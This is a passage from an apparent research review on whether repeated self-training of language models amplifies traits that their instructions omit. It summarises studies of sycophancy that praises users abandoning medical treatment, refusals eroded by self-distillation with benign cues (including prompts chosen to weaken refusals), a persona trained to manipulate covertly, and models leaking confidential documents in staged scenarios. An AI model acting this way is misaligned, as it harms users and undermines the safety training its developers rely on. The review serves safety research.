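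Earlier work on preference training found growth in features that nobody had planted. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that answers grew longer over rounds of DPO and were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that iterative DPO on a model's own samples amplified formatting habits more than a single DPO run did. In these studies a reward model chose the preferred answers, so the growth came from its preferences, and a length penalty was enough to control the growth in length.

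A developer could create a similar comparison in critique-revision training by treating each revision as the preferred answer and the first draft as the rejected one. The push on an unstated trait would then depend on how much more or less often the trait appears in revisions than in drafts.

### Growth usually costs coherence

In most runs where a trait grew, the text got worse. By the final rounds of one supervised run, the judge gave the lucky model close to the maximum score for luckiness, but the model's answers were mostly strings of clovers, sparkles and other emojis. When hopelessness grew in Llama-3.3-70B, the model got stuck repeating apologies. Some of the measured growth may therefore be an artefact of the judge, since a row of four-leaf clovers is "lucky" without expressing anything a user would recognise as a belief.

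Roe and colleagues see this trade-off as a natural safeguard, because a developer is unlikely to release a model that answers in emojis. The safeguard is weakest for sycophancy. In the supervised runs where sycophancy grew, the answers became repetitive praise but remained fluent on the surface. They congratulated users who had stopped taking their medication or wanted to treat a condition with essential oils instead of surgery, and never advised against either choice. A developer checking only for readable text could miss this.

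Preference training also partly avoids the trade-off. In most of the lucky runs where the trait grew, the judge's coherence scores stayed high. The branching factor, which estimates how many next words a model treats as plausible at each step, rose along with the trait, so the model was finding more ways to express the trait instead of repeating one. The branching factor fell sharply in only three runs, which used the weaker β settings and larger datasets, and those runs also lost coherence.

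Some damage still showed up outside the judge's scores. In the example the researchers examined, average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth round, and the blissful model's answers turned into long runs of short, soothing statements. The researchers doubt that a company would release such a model. The training settings could also explain part of the difference between the methods. The peak learning rate was 15 times lower in the preference runs than in the supervised ones, and raising it made the preference-trained models incoherent as well.

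### Planted traits and existing ones

The supervised experiment is most useful as a control for critique-revision training. The writer and the learner saw the same prompts, and nobody asked the writer to criticise or revise anything, so there was no context gap. The result suggests that repetition alone seldom makes a trait grow. It provides little evidence about what happens when a critique pushes the trait in the same direction every round, as in the toy model.

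The iterated-learning theory of Ren and colleagues predicts that a restarted chain drifts towards whatever the initial model already finds likely. A planted trait starts out unlikely (before planting, Qwen3-4B scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness), so the theory suggests that it should fade, and it usually did. The theory suggests that an unstated disposition in the original sense, such as a phrase the initial model already favours, should grow, but Roe and colleagues did not test any.

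The experiment was too small to rule out smaller effects. With 12 questions per trait and a threshold of 15 points, it could not distinguish a change from 10 to 12 per cent of answers from noise. Most supervised runs used tens or hundreds of answers per round, compared with hundreds of thousands in the original Constitutional AI recipe. Roe and colleagues saw little further change as they added data, but caution that this may not hold at the scale of pretraining. Guo and colleagues, who used 50,000 passages per generation, argue that a larger sample slows the growth of a model's biases but doesn't stop it.

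The researchers strengthened the result by using deliberately extreme seed examples. They did so because they had seen no growth in more realistic setups and reasoned that gentler conditions would be even less likely to produce it. That reasoning holds for planted traits under plain self-training, but it doesn't cover a mild habit that the critique context keeps bringing out.

### Biases that a model already had

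Two other studies followed biases that models had before the experiment began. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked the political slant of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 1,518 real news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets. They then had it write a synthetic version of each article and trained the next model on those versions, continuing for ten generations. A classifier trained on human-written news labelled the slant of the output.

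Before any fine-tuning, 47 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 48 per cent were centrist, so very few leaned left. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54 per cent. The share then rose to 68 per cent by the sixth generation and levelled off. In one example, the criticism disappeared from an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, and "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants".

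This political slant is much closer to an unstated disposition than a planted trait is, but the training recipe probably contributed to its growth. GPT-2 generated text deterministically and the researchers trained it for five epochs per generation, and both choices can strengthen a model's most common habits. The text was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and it is unclear how reliably a classifier trained on human-written news can judge its politics.

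Mixing real articles back in helped in this experiment. When Wang and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the real articles in each round, the right-leaning share was 42 per cent at generation ten, and the text stayed coherent. In a second experiment, they started from only centrist articles. Keeping real articles again preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share still rose from 73 to 88 per cent. The retained articles were centrist too, so they reinforced the slant. For critique-revision training, this suggests that human-written data would protect against drift in an unstated trait only if the data doesn't share that trait.

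Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and declining quality have different causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that correlated with the change in bias and 1,033 had weights that correlated with the change in quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap suggests that the groups are unrelated rather than unusually separate. These correlations can't show which neurons cause either effect.

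Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied the link between gender and occupation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model but still small by current standards. They trained it on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, had it write new ones at temperature 0.9, and continued training it on those for five rounds. Their main measure compares how often the model names the right profession for men and for women, and a higher score means a larger gap.

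The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model completed the openings of real biographies. When it wrote from a few complete examples, the score reached 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth. On a separate test, the share of stereotyped choices ended about where it began. Proskurina and colleagues report that bias also worsened when they restarted training each round, so restarts may not reliably contain existing biases. These uneven results suggest that the amount of growth depends heavily on how the model generates its data and which measure researchers use.

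The researchers argue that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. After the first round of completing real openings, the gap score rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved. By the fifth round the test score had fallen from 42 to 32, so the rise in bias came a few rounds at most before the decline. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, fell throughout because the researchers computed it on the model's own training data. It also fell in the GPT-2 study, where repetition made the text easier to predict. In both cases, a developer who monitored only perplexity would have concluded that training was going well.

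### Model collapse, and a phrase that the sampler planted

These studies belong to a larger literature on *model collapse*, in which generative models get worse as developers train them on more and more model-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three errors that accumulate: each generation sees only a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, so collapse can make a common habit more dominant even when nothing in training favors it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether mixing in real data keeps training stable or only delays the decline.

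Some of the fastest collapse in experiments may come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for generating text with language models. When a developer gives a batch of requests one fixed random seed, every request receives the same random draws. These draws favour certain words at certain positions, so unrelated answers can contain the same phrases. If the developer trains the model on those answers and reuses the seed in the next round, the draws favour the same words again.

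Liu and Han had StableLM-2-1.6B write 2,100 training texts per generation and restarted from the base weights each time. When they used one seed throughout, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. It ended at about 0.95 with a new seed for each generation and stayed above 0.99 with a separate seed for each request. In the single-seed run, one phrase came to appear in nearly every sample. When Liu and Han sampled that run's trained model with separate seeds, the phrase still opened 46 per cent of its texts, so the model had learned it.

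Restarting did not prevent a phrase from growing here, because its growth came from the same random draws recurring in every generation rather than any strong preference in the original model. The same could happen to a developer who generates several rounds of revisions with one fixed seed at temperature 1, although Liu and Han did not see the effect at 0.7. A researcher who found a new stock phrase in the trained model might then blame the critiques. Liu and Han fix this by giving each request its own seed, which takes one line of code.

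## Can self-distillation with harmless instructions make a safe model less safe?

In the supervised experiments by Roe and colleagues, the writer had no extra text in its context, and repeated training seldom strengthened a trait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the writer a short cue, such as the word "Excellent", and repeated the training many times. Two models that had refused harmful requests then complied with almost all of them, which the researchers call *progressive misalignment*. Their paper appeared in October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or reply yet, so the evidence comes from one team's work with two model families.

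### Refusals plus one word of praise

In recursive self-distillation, the teacher (which sees the cue) gets the student's new weights after every training step. Each step uses one prompt and one answer, so a round is far shorter than in the experiments by Roe and colleagues.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked mainly with Microsoft's open model Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. They trained all the weights on 20 harmful prompts about weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm. Before training, Qwen3 refused almost all of them in a sentence or two. Phi-4 more often redirected the conversation. When a prompt asked how to hack into someone's account, for example, it explained how users can secure their own. A few of its answers were less clear-cut. One declined to help with an improvised weapon but then listed household objects that might serve in self-defence. The researchers count all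 of these answers as safe.

They tried three cues. "I like Owls" is unrelated to the requests, "Excellent" has no obvious effect on them, and "Do not help with my request" is a control that should make refusals firmer.

The researchers then tested the trained models on two sets of harmful requests that did not include the training prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 questions, and its score is the share that a model complies with, as judged by a separate model. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts and scores how harmful each answer is, from 0 to 1. Before this training, Phi-4 complied with 26 per cent of SORRY-Bench questions and Qwen3 with 31 per cent.

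With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training, in which the teacher writes the answers, raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 94 per cent for Phi-4 and 97 per cent for Qwen3. "I like Owls" raised it to 89 per cent for Phi-4. On-policy training, in which the student writes the answers, had smaller effects, with compliance reaching 47 to 57 per cent with "Excellent" and 73 per cent for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". StrongREJECT scores also rose sharply with both cues, while the control cue lowered them or left them about the same.

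The off-policy runs with "Excellent" needed only 80 updates for Phi-4 (four passes through the 20 prompts) and 120 for Qwen3 (six passes). Afterwards, the models did as well as before on school mathematics and an instruction-following test, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have noticed nothing wrong.

Self-distillation eventually makes a model produce nonsense, such as echoing the cue, so the researchers discarded checkpoints in which more than 5 per cent of answers were broken. The headline figures come from the remaining checkpoint with the highest combined score on held-out questions from the two benchmarks. This is a fair way to show how bad the problem can get, but it doesn't show how a model would behave after a number of rounds the developer chose in advance.

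A model can comply with a dangerous request without giving useful help. For example, one published answer from the trained Qwen3 to a question about killing a polar bear reads like a fantasy story with swords and bone armour. In one run where Qwen3 complied with 88 per cent of SORRY-Bench, its average StrongREJECT score was 41 per cent of the maximum. The loss of refusals is still serious, but the compliance rate probably overstates how much dangerous help the model gives.

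### How harmful do the prompts have to be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced some of the harmful prompts with random harmless ones, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year. They also tried training only on harmless prompts, using the model's gradients to select ones that seemed likely to push it towards compliance. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance with "Excellent" as the cue.

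| Training prompts | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 47–57% (both models) | 97% | 47–57% (both models) |
| 15 harmful, 5 random harmless | 99% | 79% | 88% | 49% |
| 10 harmful, 10 random harmless | 94% | 98% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |
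| Harmless, selected to raise compliance | 70% | 70% | 83% | 53% |
| Harmless, with the lowest predicted effect | 55% | 47% | 28% | 23% |

Five harmful prompts out of 20 were enough to cause a large rise in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen3 became safer. Each mixture was used in only one training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

The table also gives reason to doubt that on-policy training is inherently milder. When all 20 prompts were harmful, the researchers used smaller update steps for on-policy training than for off-policy. For Phi-4 with ten harmful prompts, they used the same step size for both, and the on-policy model reached 98 per cent. Some of the gap in the main experiment may therefore come from the training settings.

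The last row tests a safeguard in which the researchers trained on the 20 harmless prompts that the gradient method rated least likely to raise compliance. This worked for Qwen3 but not for Phi-4, whose compliance about doubled. The Phi-4 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that randomly chosen harmless prompts do not cause misalignment. That claim rests on preliminary runs, for which the paper gives no figures. If the claim holds for Phi-4, the prompts rated safest did more damage than random ones would have, which suggests that the ratings are unreliable for that model. Otherwise, harmless prompts are riskier than the paper implies.

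The successful selection of harmless prompts is also limited evidence about accidents, because the researchers searched for prompts that would do damage, using a model they had already misaligned as a guide. They showed that such prompts exist and that reading the training data would not reveal the danger. A developer who picks harmless prompts for other reasons might seldom end up with such a set, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

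### Simulated users and larger models

A fixed one-word cue is artificial, so the researchers also had a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, play a friendly user. One persona was an enthusiastic learner, and the other valued practical usefulness. In the on-policy runs, the user commented on each answer and was told to give only positive feedback and accept refusals without objection. In the off-policy runs, the user stated a preference before the model answered, such as for clear main ideas and accessible language.

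Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent with the comments and 64 per cent with the stated preferences. The enthusiastic learner produced the highest StrongREJECT score, 41 per cent. The effect was smaller than with the fixed cues, but it came from text that a developer might reasonably collect from real users.

The on-policy user had to praise whatever the model wrote, so it praised refusals at first and then any unsafe answers that appeared later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that all the answers were safe at the start. Unconditional praise could explain why compliance kept growing once it had begun, but not why it began. The off-policy user never saw an answer, so it couldn't praise unsafe ones. But a user who asks for a clear, useful explanation may make a model slightly more inclined to explain something, even if the user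 also says that refusals are welcome.

The researchers also ran off-policy training with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance rose more in larger models. The smallest model became less compliant, while the largest gained 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. They suggest that larger models respond more to text in their context, so a cue shifts their predictions further and gives the student more to learn.

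Smaller models also complied more often before training, which left them less room to rise, but that can't explain why the smallest model's compliance fell. On SORRY-Bench, the 14B model gained 66 points, about as much as the 32B model, because both finished close to the maximum. It is therefore unclear whether the problem keeps getting worse in much larger models, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

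### Why the cue's first effect is misleading

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the previous round's change. When they compared the trained and original models at every position in the answer, the difference grew as training went on and was mostly in the first few tokens. This fits earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that starts with an agreeable phrase often goes on to help.

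On this account, the control cue did no damage because it made refusal openings more likely still.

But the other two cues also seemed safe at first. When the researchers added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt without any training, compliance with harmful requests stayed level or fell. The toy model of repeated rounds assumes a constant shift, so it can't produce the steep rise in compliance that followed training.

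One possible explanation is that a compliance rate does not capture changes in rare answers. Suppose a model opens its reply to a clearly harmful request with an agreeable phrase once in 10,000 tries, and the cue raises the log-odds of this by 1. The rate becomes about 2.7 in 10,000, which no benchmark with a few hundred questions would detect. If each round trained the model to match its cued rate fully, and the cue kept adding 1 to the log-odds, the rate would be about 45 per cent after nine rounds. The toy model could then predict the openings correctly and be wrong only about the benchmark score. For the score to fall as well, the cue would have to make the model more cautious on borderline questions, which is possible but nobody has checked.

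The loss function makes this explanation more plausible. Self-distillation compares the full set of probabilities at each position, so the student learns the probability of an agreeable opening even if the sampled answer starts with "I'm sorry". Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 sampled refusals would almost never train the student on such an opening.

Another explanation is that the cue's effect changes as the model's weights change. "Excellent" might make the original model slightly more careful but make a later, more agreeable version more likely to help. The simulated users' unconditional praise could have worked this way.

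Refusals could also weaken even if the cue never favours compliance. Training a model to behave as if someone had just praised it could make its tone warmer and more eager, and this could affect refusals too because tone and refusals depend on the same weights. Measuring how the cue affects the original model's compliance would not reveal this risk either.

The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved but not whether they moved towards compliance, so their results can't separate these explanations. A direct check would be to measure the probability that a response opens with a refusal, with and without the cue in the prompt, after each pass through the data. The paper's prompt-only test covers just the original models.

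### Is a hidden willingness growing, or is refusal wearing away?

A language model can answer harmful questions before any safety training, and safety training teaches it to refuse. Progressive misalignment could mean that a willingness to comply survives underneath the refusals and that the loop amplifies it. It could also mean that the loop damages the refusal behaviour, so the model defaults to answering, as it does with every other request. Both would be equally bad for a developer, but only amplification would suggest that the loop selectively strengthens a model's unstated tendencies.

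Some evidence supports the amplification account. Both models complied with more than a quarter of SORRY-Bench requests before training, so they already had a measurable tendency to comply. The 20 training answers also contained no instructions for causing harm, so the trained models' detailed answers must have come from what the models already knew. But this shows only that they had the knowledge, which a model that had merely stopped refusing would also use.

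The results across model sizes are evidence against a simple version of amplification, in which a stronger starting tendency leads to more growth. The small models complied more often to begin with, but their compliance grew the least. The prompt-only test also fits this account poorly, because the cue produced no measurable increase in willingness.

Several findings fit the erosion account better. The changes occurred mostly where safety training has most of its effect, and the models kept their other abilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other studies have found that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data can weaken refusals. Roe and colleagues found that traits instilled by fine-tuning usually held steady or weakened over repeated rounds, and developers train models to refuse in much the same way.

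Yet not all training erodes refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the 20 safe answers that the teacher had written with "Excellent" in view, compliance fell slightly. Compliance also didn't rise when they used self-distillation but kept the teacher at its original weights. Something in the recursive loop must therefore push against refusal. Most likely, the cue at the start of each answer gives a small push, which has a large effect because refusal depends so heavily on the first few words.

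Both benchmarks also measure only compliance with harmful requests. The paper calls the trained models misaligned, but it doesn't test whether they lie, pursue goals of their own or give harmful advice to people who asked for something else. Progressive misalignment, as measured so far, is narrower than emergent misalignment, which includes those behaviours.

### Why repeated fine-tuning gave a different result

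Three differences may explain the apparent conflict with Roe and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued training the same weights, put a cue in the teacher's context in every round, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities rather than only on sampled text. Based on the combinations tried so far, none of these seems to be enough alone.

| Experiment | Extra context for the writer | Writer updated each round | Training target | Result |
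|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, continued supervised training | None | Yes | Sampled text | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, continued preference training | None | Yes | Preferred and rejected answers | Traits often grew |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, plain fine-tuning | Cue | No | Sampled text | Compliance fell slightly |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, frozen teacher | Cue | No | Token probabilities | Compliance did not rise |
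| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, recursive training | Cue | Yes | Token probabilities | Compliance rose sharply |

Growth also occurred without a cue in the second row, where each round pushed away from an earlier model. Both cases of growth therefore combined a push in a consistent direction with weights that carried each change into the next round. Continued supervised training without a cue also accumulates changes in the weights, but it has no such push. A frozen teacher supplies a push, but only as far as the teacher's own behaviour with the cue present, which was still safe.

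This would reconcile the two studies, but it is untested. Nobody has added a cue to Roe and colleagues' supervised experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not restart their student from the original weights in each round. The studies also differ in two ways that the table leaves out, either of which could matter. Roe and colleagues used LoRA adapters and planted personas such as superstitious optimism, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all the weights and measured refusals.

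The table also has no experiment that combines a cue, an updated writer and sampled text, as repeated critique-revision training would. If the cue works mainly by changing the probability of rare openings, sampled text should carry much less of the effect, since most small datasets would contain none of those openings. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of revisions would contain some, so sampling could offer less protection at that scale.

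### Self-distillation from real conversations

Recursive self-distillation does not always have such dramatic effects. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used it to learn from about 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. The teacher's extra context was the user's next message. If someone asked for a yes or no and then complained about getting a full sentence, the teacher, with the complaint in its context, gave the unwanted words a lower probability.

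The gains were mostly modest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, barely changed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Kleine Buening and colleagues as reporting a limited effect on alignment, and they ask whether self-distillation is more likely to damage alignment than to improve it. The two studies can't be compared directly, because Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly use "alignment" to mean being helpful and following instructions. They did not test how their models respond to harmful requests, so the models could have become less safe without the reported scores showing it.

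Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the context gap was close to zero for every token in example conversations where the user's next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as a multiplication question after a draft email. Yet "I like Owls", which is just as irrelevant to a request about hacking, led to large changes. A gap close to zero could still add up if the same cue recurs in every round, whereas thousands of unrelated messages would push the model in different directions and largely cancel out. The training text also differed, because Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment used answers that older GPT models had already written, so their model's changes didn't affect the text it learned from.

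Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments with simulated users support the idea that repetition matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on comments from a user who always preferred short, casual and beginner-friendly answers. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model's style soon changed to match. Steady feedback can therefore change a model's style quickly and in either direction. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

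Other ways of training a model to agree with itself also have mixed effects. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs or across repeated samples. They used 108 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned to misbehave. The outcomes varied widely. Because the models were already misaligned, the study can't confirm that a safe model becomes unsafe, but it gives another reason not to assume that self-generated training is neutral.

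### How far this carries over to critique-revision training

A constitution that addresses harm is more like the control cue than like "Excellent". The original Constitutional AI principles all concerned harmlessness, so the context pushed the model towards refusal on the prompts where refusals were at stake. Other researchers use self-distillation to make models safer. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher sees a written safety policy, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the policy. In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's context contains instructions to explicitly refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones without refusals or safety disclaimers.

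This kind of safety training could still carry a risk because its instruction for harmless requests tells the teacher not to refuse. The experiments with selected harmless prompts suggest that repeated training on harmless requests can weaken refusals of other requests. Training on harmful requests at the same time counteracts this and may well be enough to prevent it. Developers could check by training on each half of the data separately and testing refusals after each.

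The usual critique-revision pipeline also runs only one round of training, on a finished dataset, so it is closer to the plain fine-tuning and frozen-teacher runs, where compliance did not rise, than to the recursive ones. Bai and colleagues revised the same answer four times, but this is not recursive training, because the model's weights stay the same between revisions. A large dataset is more varied than 20 prompts, although the experiments with mixed prompts suggest that variety alone may not prevent compliance from rising.

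However, a critique usually contains much more information than the one-word cue "Excellent", and it responds to the particular answer. If larger shifts in the teacher's predictions make the loop stronger, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest, a critique could have a much stronger effect. Whether it makes refusal more or less likely would depend on the principles and on what the critic happens to emphasise.

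The simulated readers who asked for clear, accessible and useful explanations were in effect stating principles about style, and repeated training on their preferences doubled Qwen3's compliance in the worst case. Critique-revision would come closest to these conditions if a developer wrote a constitution about clarity and politeness that said nothing about harm, applied it over many rounds, and let each new model write the next set of revisions. Bell and colleagues' templates included a refusal instruction that might have offset such a drift, so a developer who removed it to study style alone would need to measure refusals as well.

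## Do character and personality training change traits their instructions leave out?

Some developers already train models on constitutions that are mostly about style. In *character training*, a developer writes a description of a personality and fine-tunes a model to adopt it. The description doesn't mention most of the model's other tendencies, but experiments show that many of them change anyway, mostly in directions that the described personality implies. In the two clearest cases of an odd habit growing, a reward had favoured the habit first.

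### Ten sentences about a personality

Maiya and colleagues built the first open version of character training. They wrote 11 constitutions, most with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously." They applied each to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The student first trains with DPO on GLM 4.5 Air's answers, then on 12,000 reflections and conversations that it writes itself. The constitution is in the student's system prompt while it writes these, but the researchers remove it before training on them. Critique-revision training has the same kind of gap between the context for writing and the context for training, although here the student never criticises or rewrites anything.

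The researchers wanted the second stage to teach details that the constitution lacks. They gave the student ten requests, such as writing a letter to an older version of itself or a long Wikipedia-style biography, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. In one biography, the "nonchalant" Llama expanded its own name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, although its constitution had ten statements. Because the student fills in such details itself, its own habits could enter the data at this stage.

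The self-written stage made the personality more persistent. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more." A classifier guessed the personality from the second answer. Its score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

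The model from the first stage wrote the second-stage data, so the final model showed the trait more reliably than the model that wrote that data. This counts as amplification, but of a trait that the constitution describes and that was in the data-writing model's context throughout.

### A preference test with 144 traits

To find out what else had changed, Maiya and colleagues listed 144 one-word traits, such as "pedantic", "mystical" and "supportive". In each trial, they gave the model two of these traits and told it to adopt one for the whole conversation without saying which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such trials, about 350 per trait, they calculated each trait's Elo score, a chess-style rating based on pairwise contests.

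This method doesn't rely on the model's descriptions of itself, which the researchers consider unreliable. But it measures which of two named traits a model picks when told to pick one. A model that often picks "anxious" in this test might seldom sound anxious in ordinary use.

Before training, the three models tended to choose different traits. Qwen favoured "methodical" and "formal", Llama more often chose "colloquial", and Gemma tended to choose "excitable" and "enthusiastic". Gemma's top choice was "anxious" when it was asked which trait it would most like to adopt.

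Character training changed many traits at once. Training on a constitution about loving all living beings made the models favour gentle and contemplative traits and avoid arrogant ones. The "misaligned" constitution did roughly the reverse, making them more argumentative and less remorseful. The constitutions mainly describe the behaviour the researchers wanted, so the decline of opposite traits was largely a side effect. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution, not just its wording.

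The scores also spread out, meaning the models had stronger preferences than before. Those preferences became more similar across models, with the average rank correlation between their trait scores rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

### Does the agreement rule out amplified quirks?

The three models became much more alike, which is evidence against a simple version of the amplification hypothesis. If self-written data mainly strengthened each model's own leanings, the models should have grown apart, with Gemma becoming more anxious and Qwen more formal.

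However, the models could have become more alike while their individual quirks also grew. Suppose that each model's score for a trait is the sum of a part that all three models share and an unrelated part of its own. If the correlation between models is ρ, the models' own parts account for a share 1 − ρ of the variance. That share fell from 56 to 13 per cent. But the total variance rose, so the individual parts became larger in absolute terms if

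0.13 × (variance after training) > 0.56 × (variance before training)

This holds if the standard deviation of the scores grew by a factor of more than about 2.1. Maiya and colleagues describe the increase as dramatic but do not separate the shared part from the individual one. The calculation is rough because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and counts measurement noise as individuality. But it still shows that a correlation of 0.87 can't settle the question unless we also know how spread out the scores are. The researchers have released all the trained models, so anyone could check.

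The shared part could also have come from GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote answers that all three models trained on. The models may have converged on GLM's version of a loving assistant, including habits that the constitution never mentions. The students would then have acquired unlisted traits by transmission from another model, which would not be evidence about their own quirks. GLM was also the judge in the preference test, and the researchers acknowledge that model-based judges can introduce bias and circularity.

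The constitution may also cause the convergence. Its statements about warmth, patience, gratitude and hope bear directly on dozens of the 144 traits, so three models that all follow them would rank those traits similarly whichever teacher wrote the training answers. To separate these explanations, researchers could have each student act as its own teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, and see whether the models still converge. Testing the models between the two stages would also help, since the published comparison covers only the start and end of the pipeline.

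### Habits that changed along the way

A few of the published examples show something closer to the kind of habit a constitution would leave out. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama almost always wrote about winter, twilight or moonlight. After the first stage of training on the "humorous" constitution, it still wrote about snowflakes and winter's kiss. It wrote something different only after the self-written stage, when it produced a haiku comparing its thoughts to popcorn.

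If training on self-written text strengthened unstated habits, the final haiku should have been at least as wintry as the earlier ones, but it was less so. The evidence is only one published haiku per stage, though, and Maiya and colleagues call it anecdotal. The constitution's call for spontaneity and surprise may also have discouraged stock subjects such as winter.

The sarcastic Llama also became more prone to talking about its own character after the self-written stage, although the system prompt had told it not to disclose its traits or comment on its character. When a user asked about its favourite topic, it joked at length about being code on a server that must pretend to have preferences. The researchers noticed the same tendency in several personalities. The likely cause is the ten reflection requests, which all ask the model to write about itself.

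The self-written stage also made the "misaligned" Llama less subtle. Its constitution told it to avoid open hostility and rely on hidden influence. In the researchers' manual tests, it did this better after the first stage than after the second, when it openly recommended making a partner feel guilty and withholding affection. The researchers suggest that a model may have to give up some subtlety to express its character more consistently.

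Character training also changed benchmark scores in ways the constitutions don't mention. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the "flourishing" constitution, which values direct and honest answers, and to 47.4 with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points with both. These shifts are several times the reported margins of error. Llama's and Gemma's TruthfulQA scores moved by three points or less, so the effect seems to depend on the model. Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned personality notably reduced the models' abilities, and they don't explain Qwen's shifts, which could come from either training stage.

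### A constitution with rules about honesty and cheese

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a stage that resembles critique-revision training more closely. They worked with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and a constitution of five rules. Three are realistic: avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two are preferences for America and for six cheeses common there. The original model lacks these preferences, which makes it easy to see whether training worked.

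The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution with the same rules. The "bare" version gives no reasons for them. In the "assigned" version, the rules apply only because the constitution assigns them. The "value-grounded" version derives the other four rules from loyalty to America.

In the middle stage of training, gpt-oss-20b answers questions with the constitution in its context and an instruction to consider it while reasoning. It is then trained on those answers with the constitution removed from the context. This is one-step self-distillation, with no first draft or critique. The dataset has only 5,104 answers, more than half of them to ordinary mathematics and coding problems.

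Claude models shaped the training around that stage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents about the constitution that gpt-oss-20b read in the first stage, about 25 million tokens for each version. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and removed answers that broke a rule or reasoned from outside policies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers and supplied the reward. Any unlisted trait in the final model could therefore have come from Claude's text, Claude's filtering and judging, or gpt-oss-20b's own answers.

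After training, the models nearly always followed the stated preferences, choosing the American company and the listed cheese, which the original model rarely did. The results on harmful behaviour were less encouraging.

| Test after all three stages | Original model | Assigned rules | Bare rules | Value-grounded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in staged workplace scenarios | 2.4% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
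| Answers flagged as subtly misaligned | 1.0% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 40.5% |

The workplace scenarios give a model an email account, a goal and an opportunity to do something harmful. Khursheed and colleagues treat the increases in harmful actions for the assigned and bare versions as real, but they could not distinguish the value-grounded model from the original. No model blackmailed anyone and killings were extremely rare, so nearly all the harmful actions must have been leaks of confidential documents.

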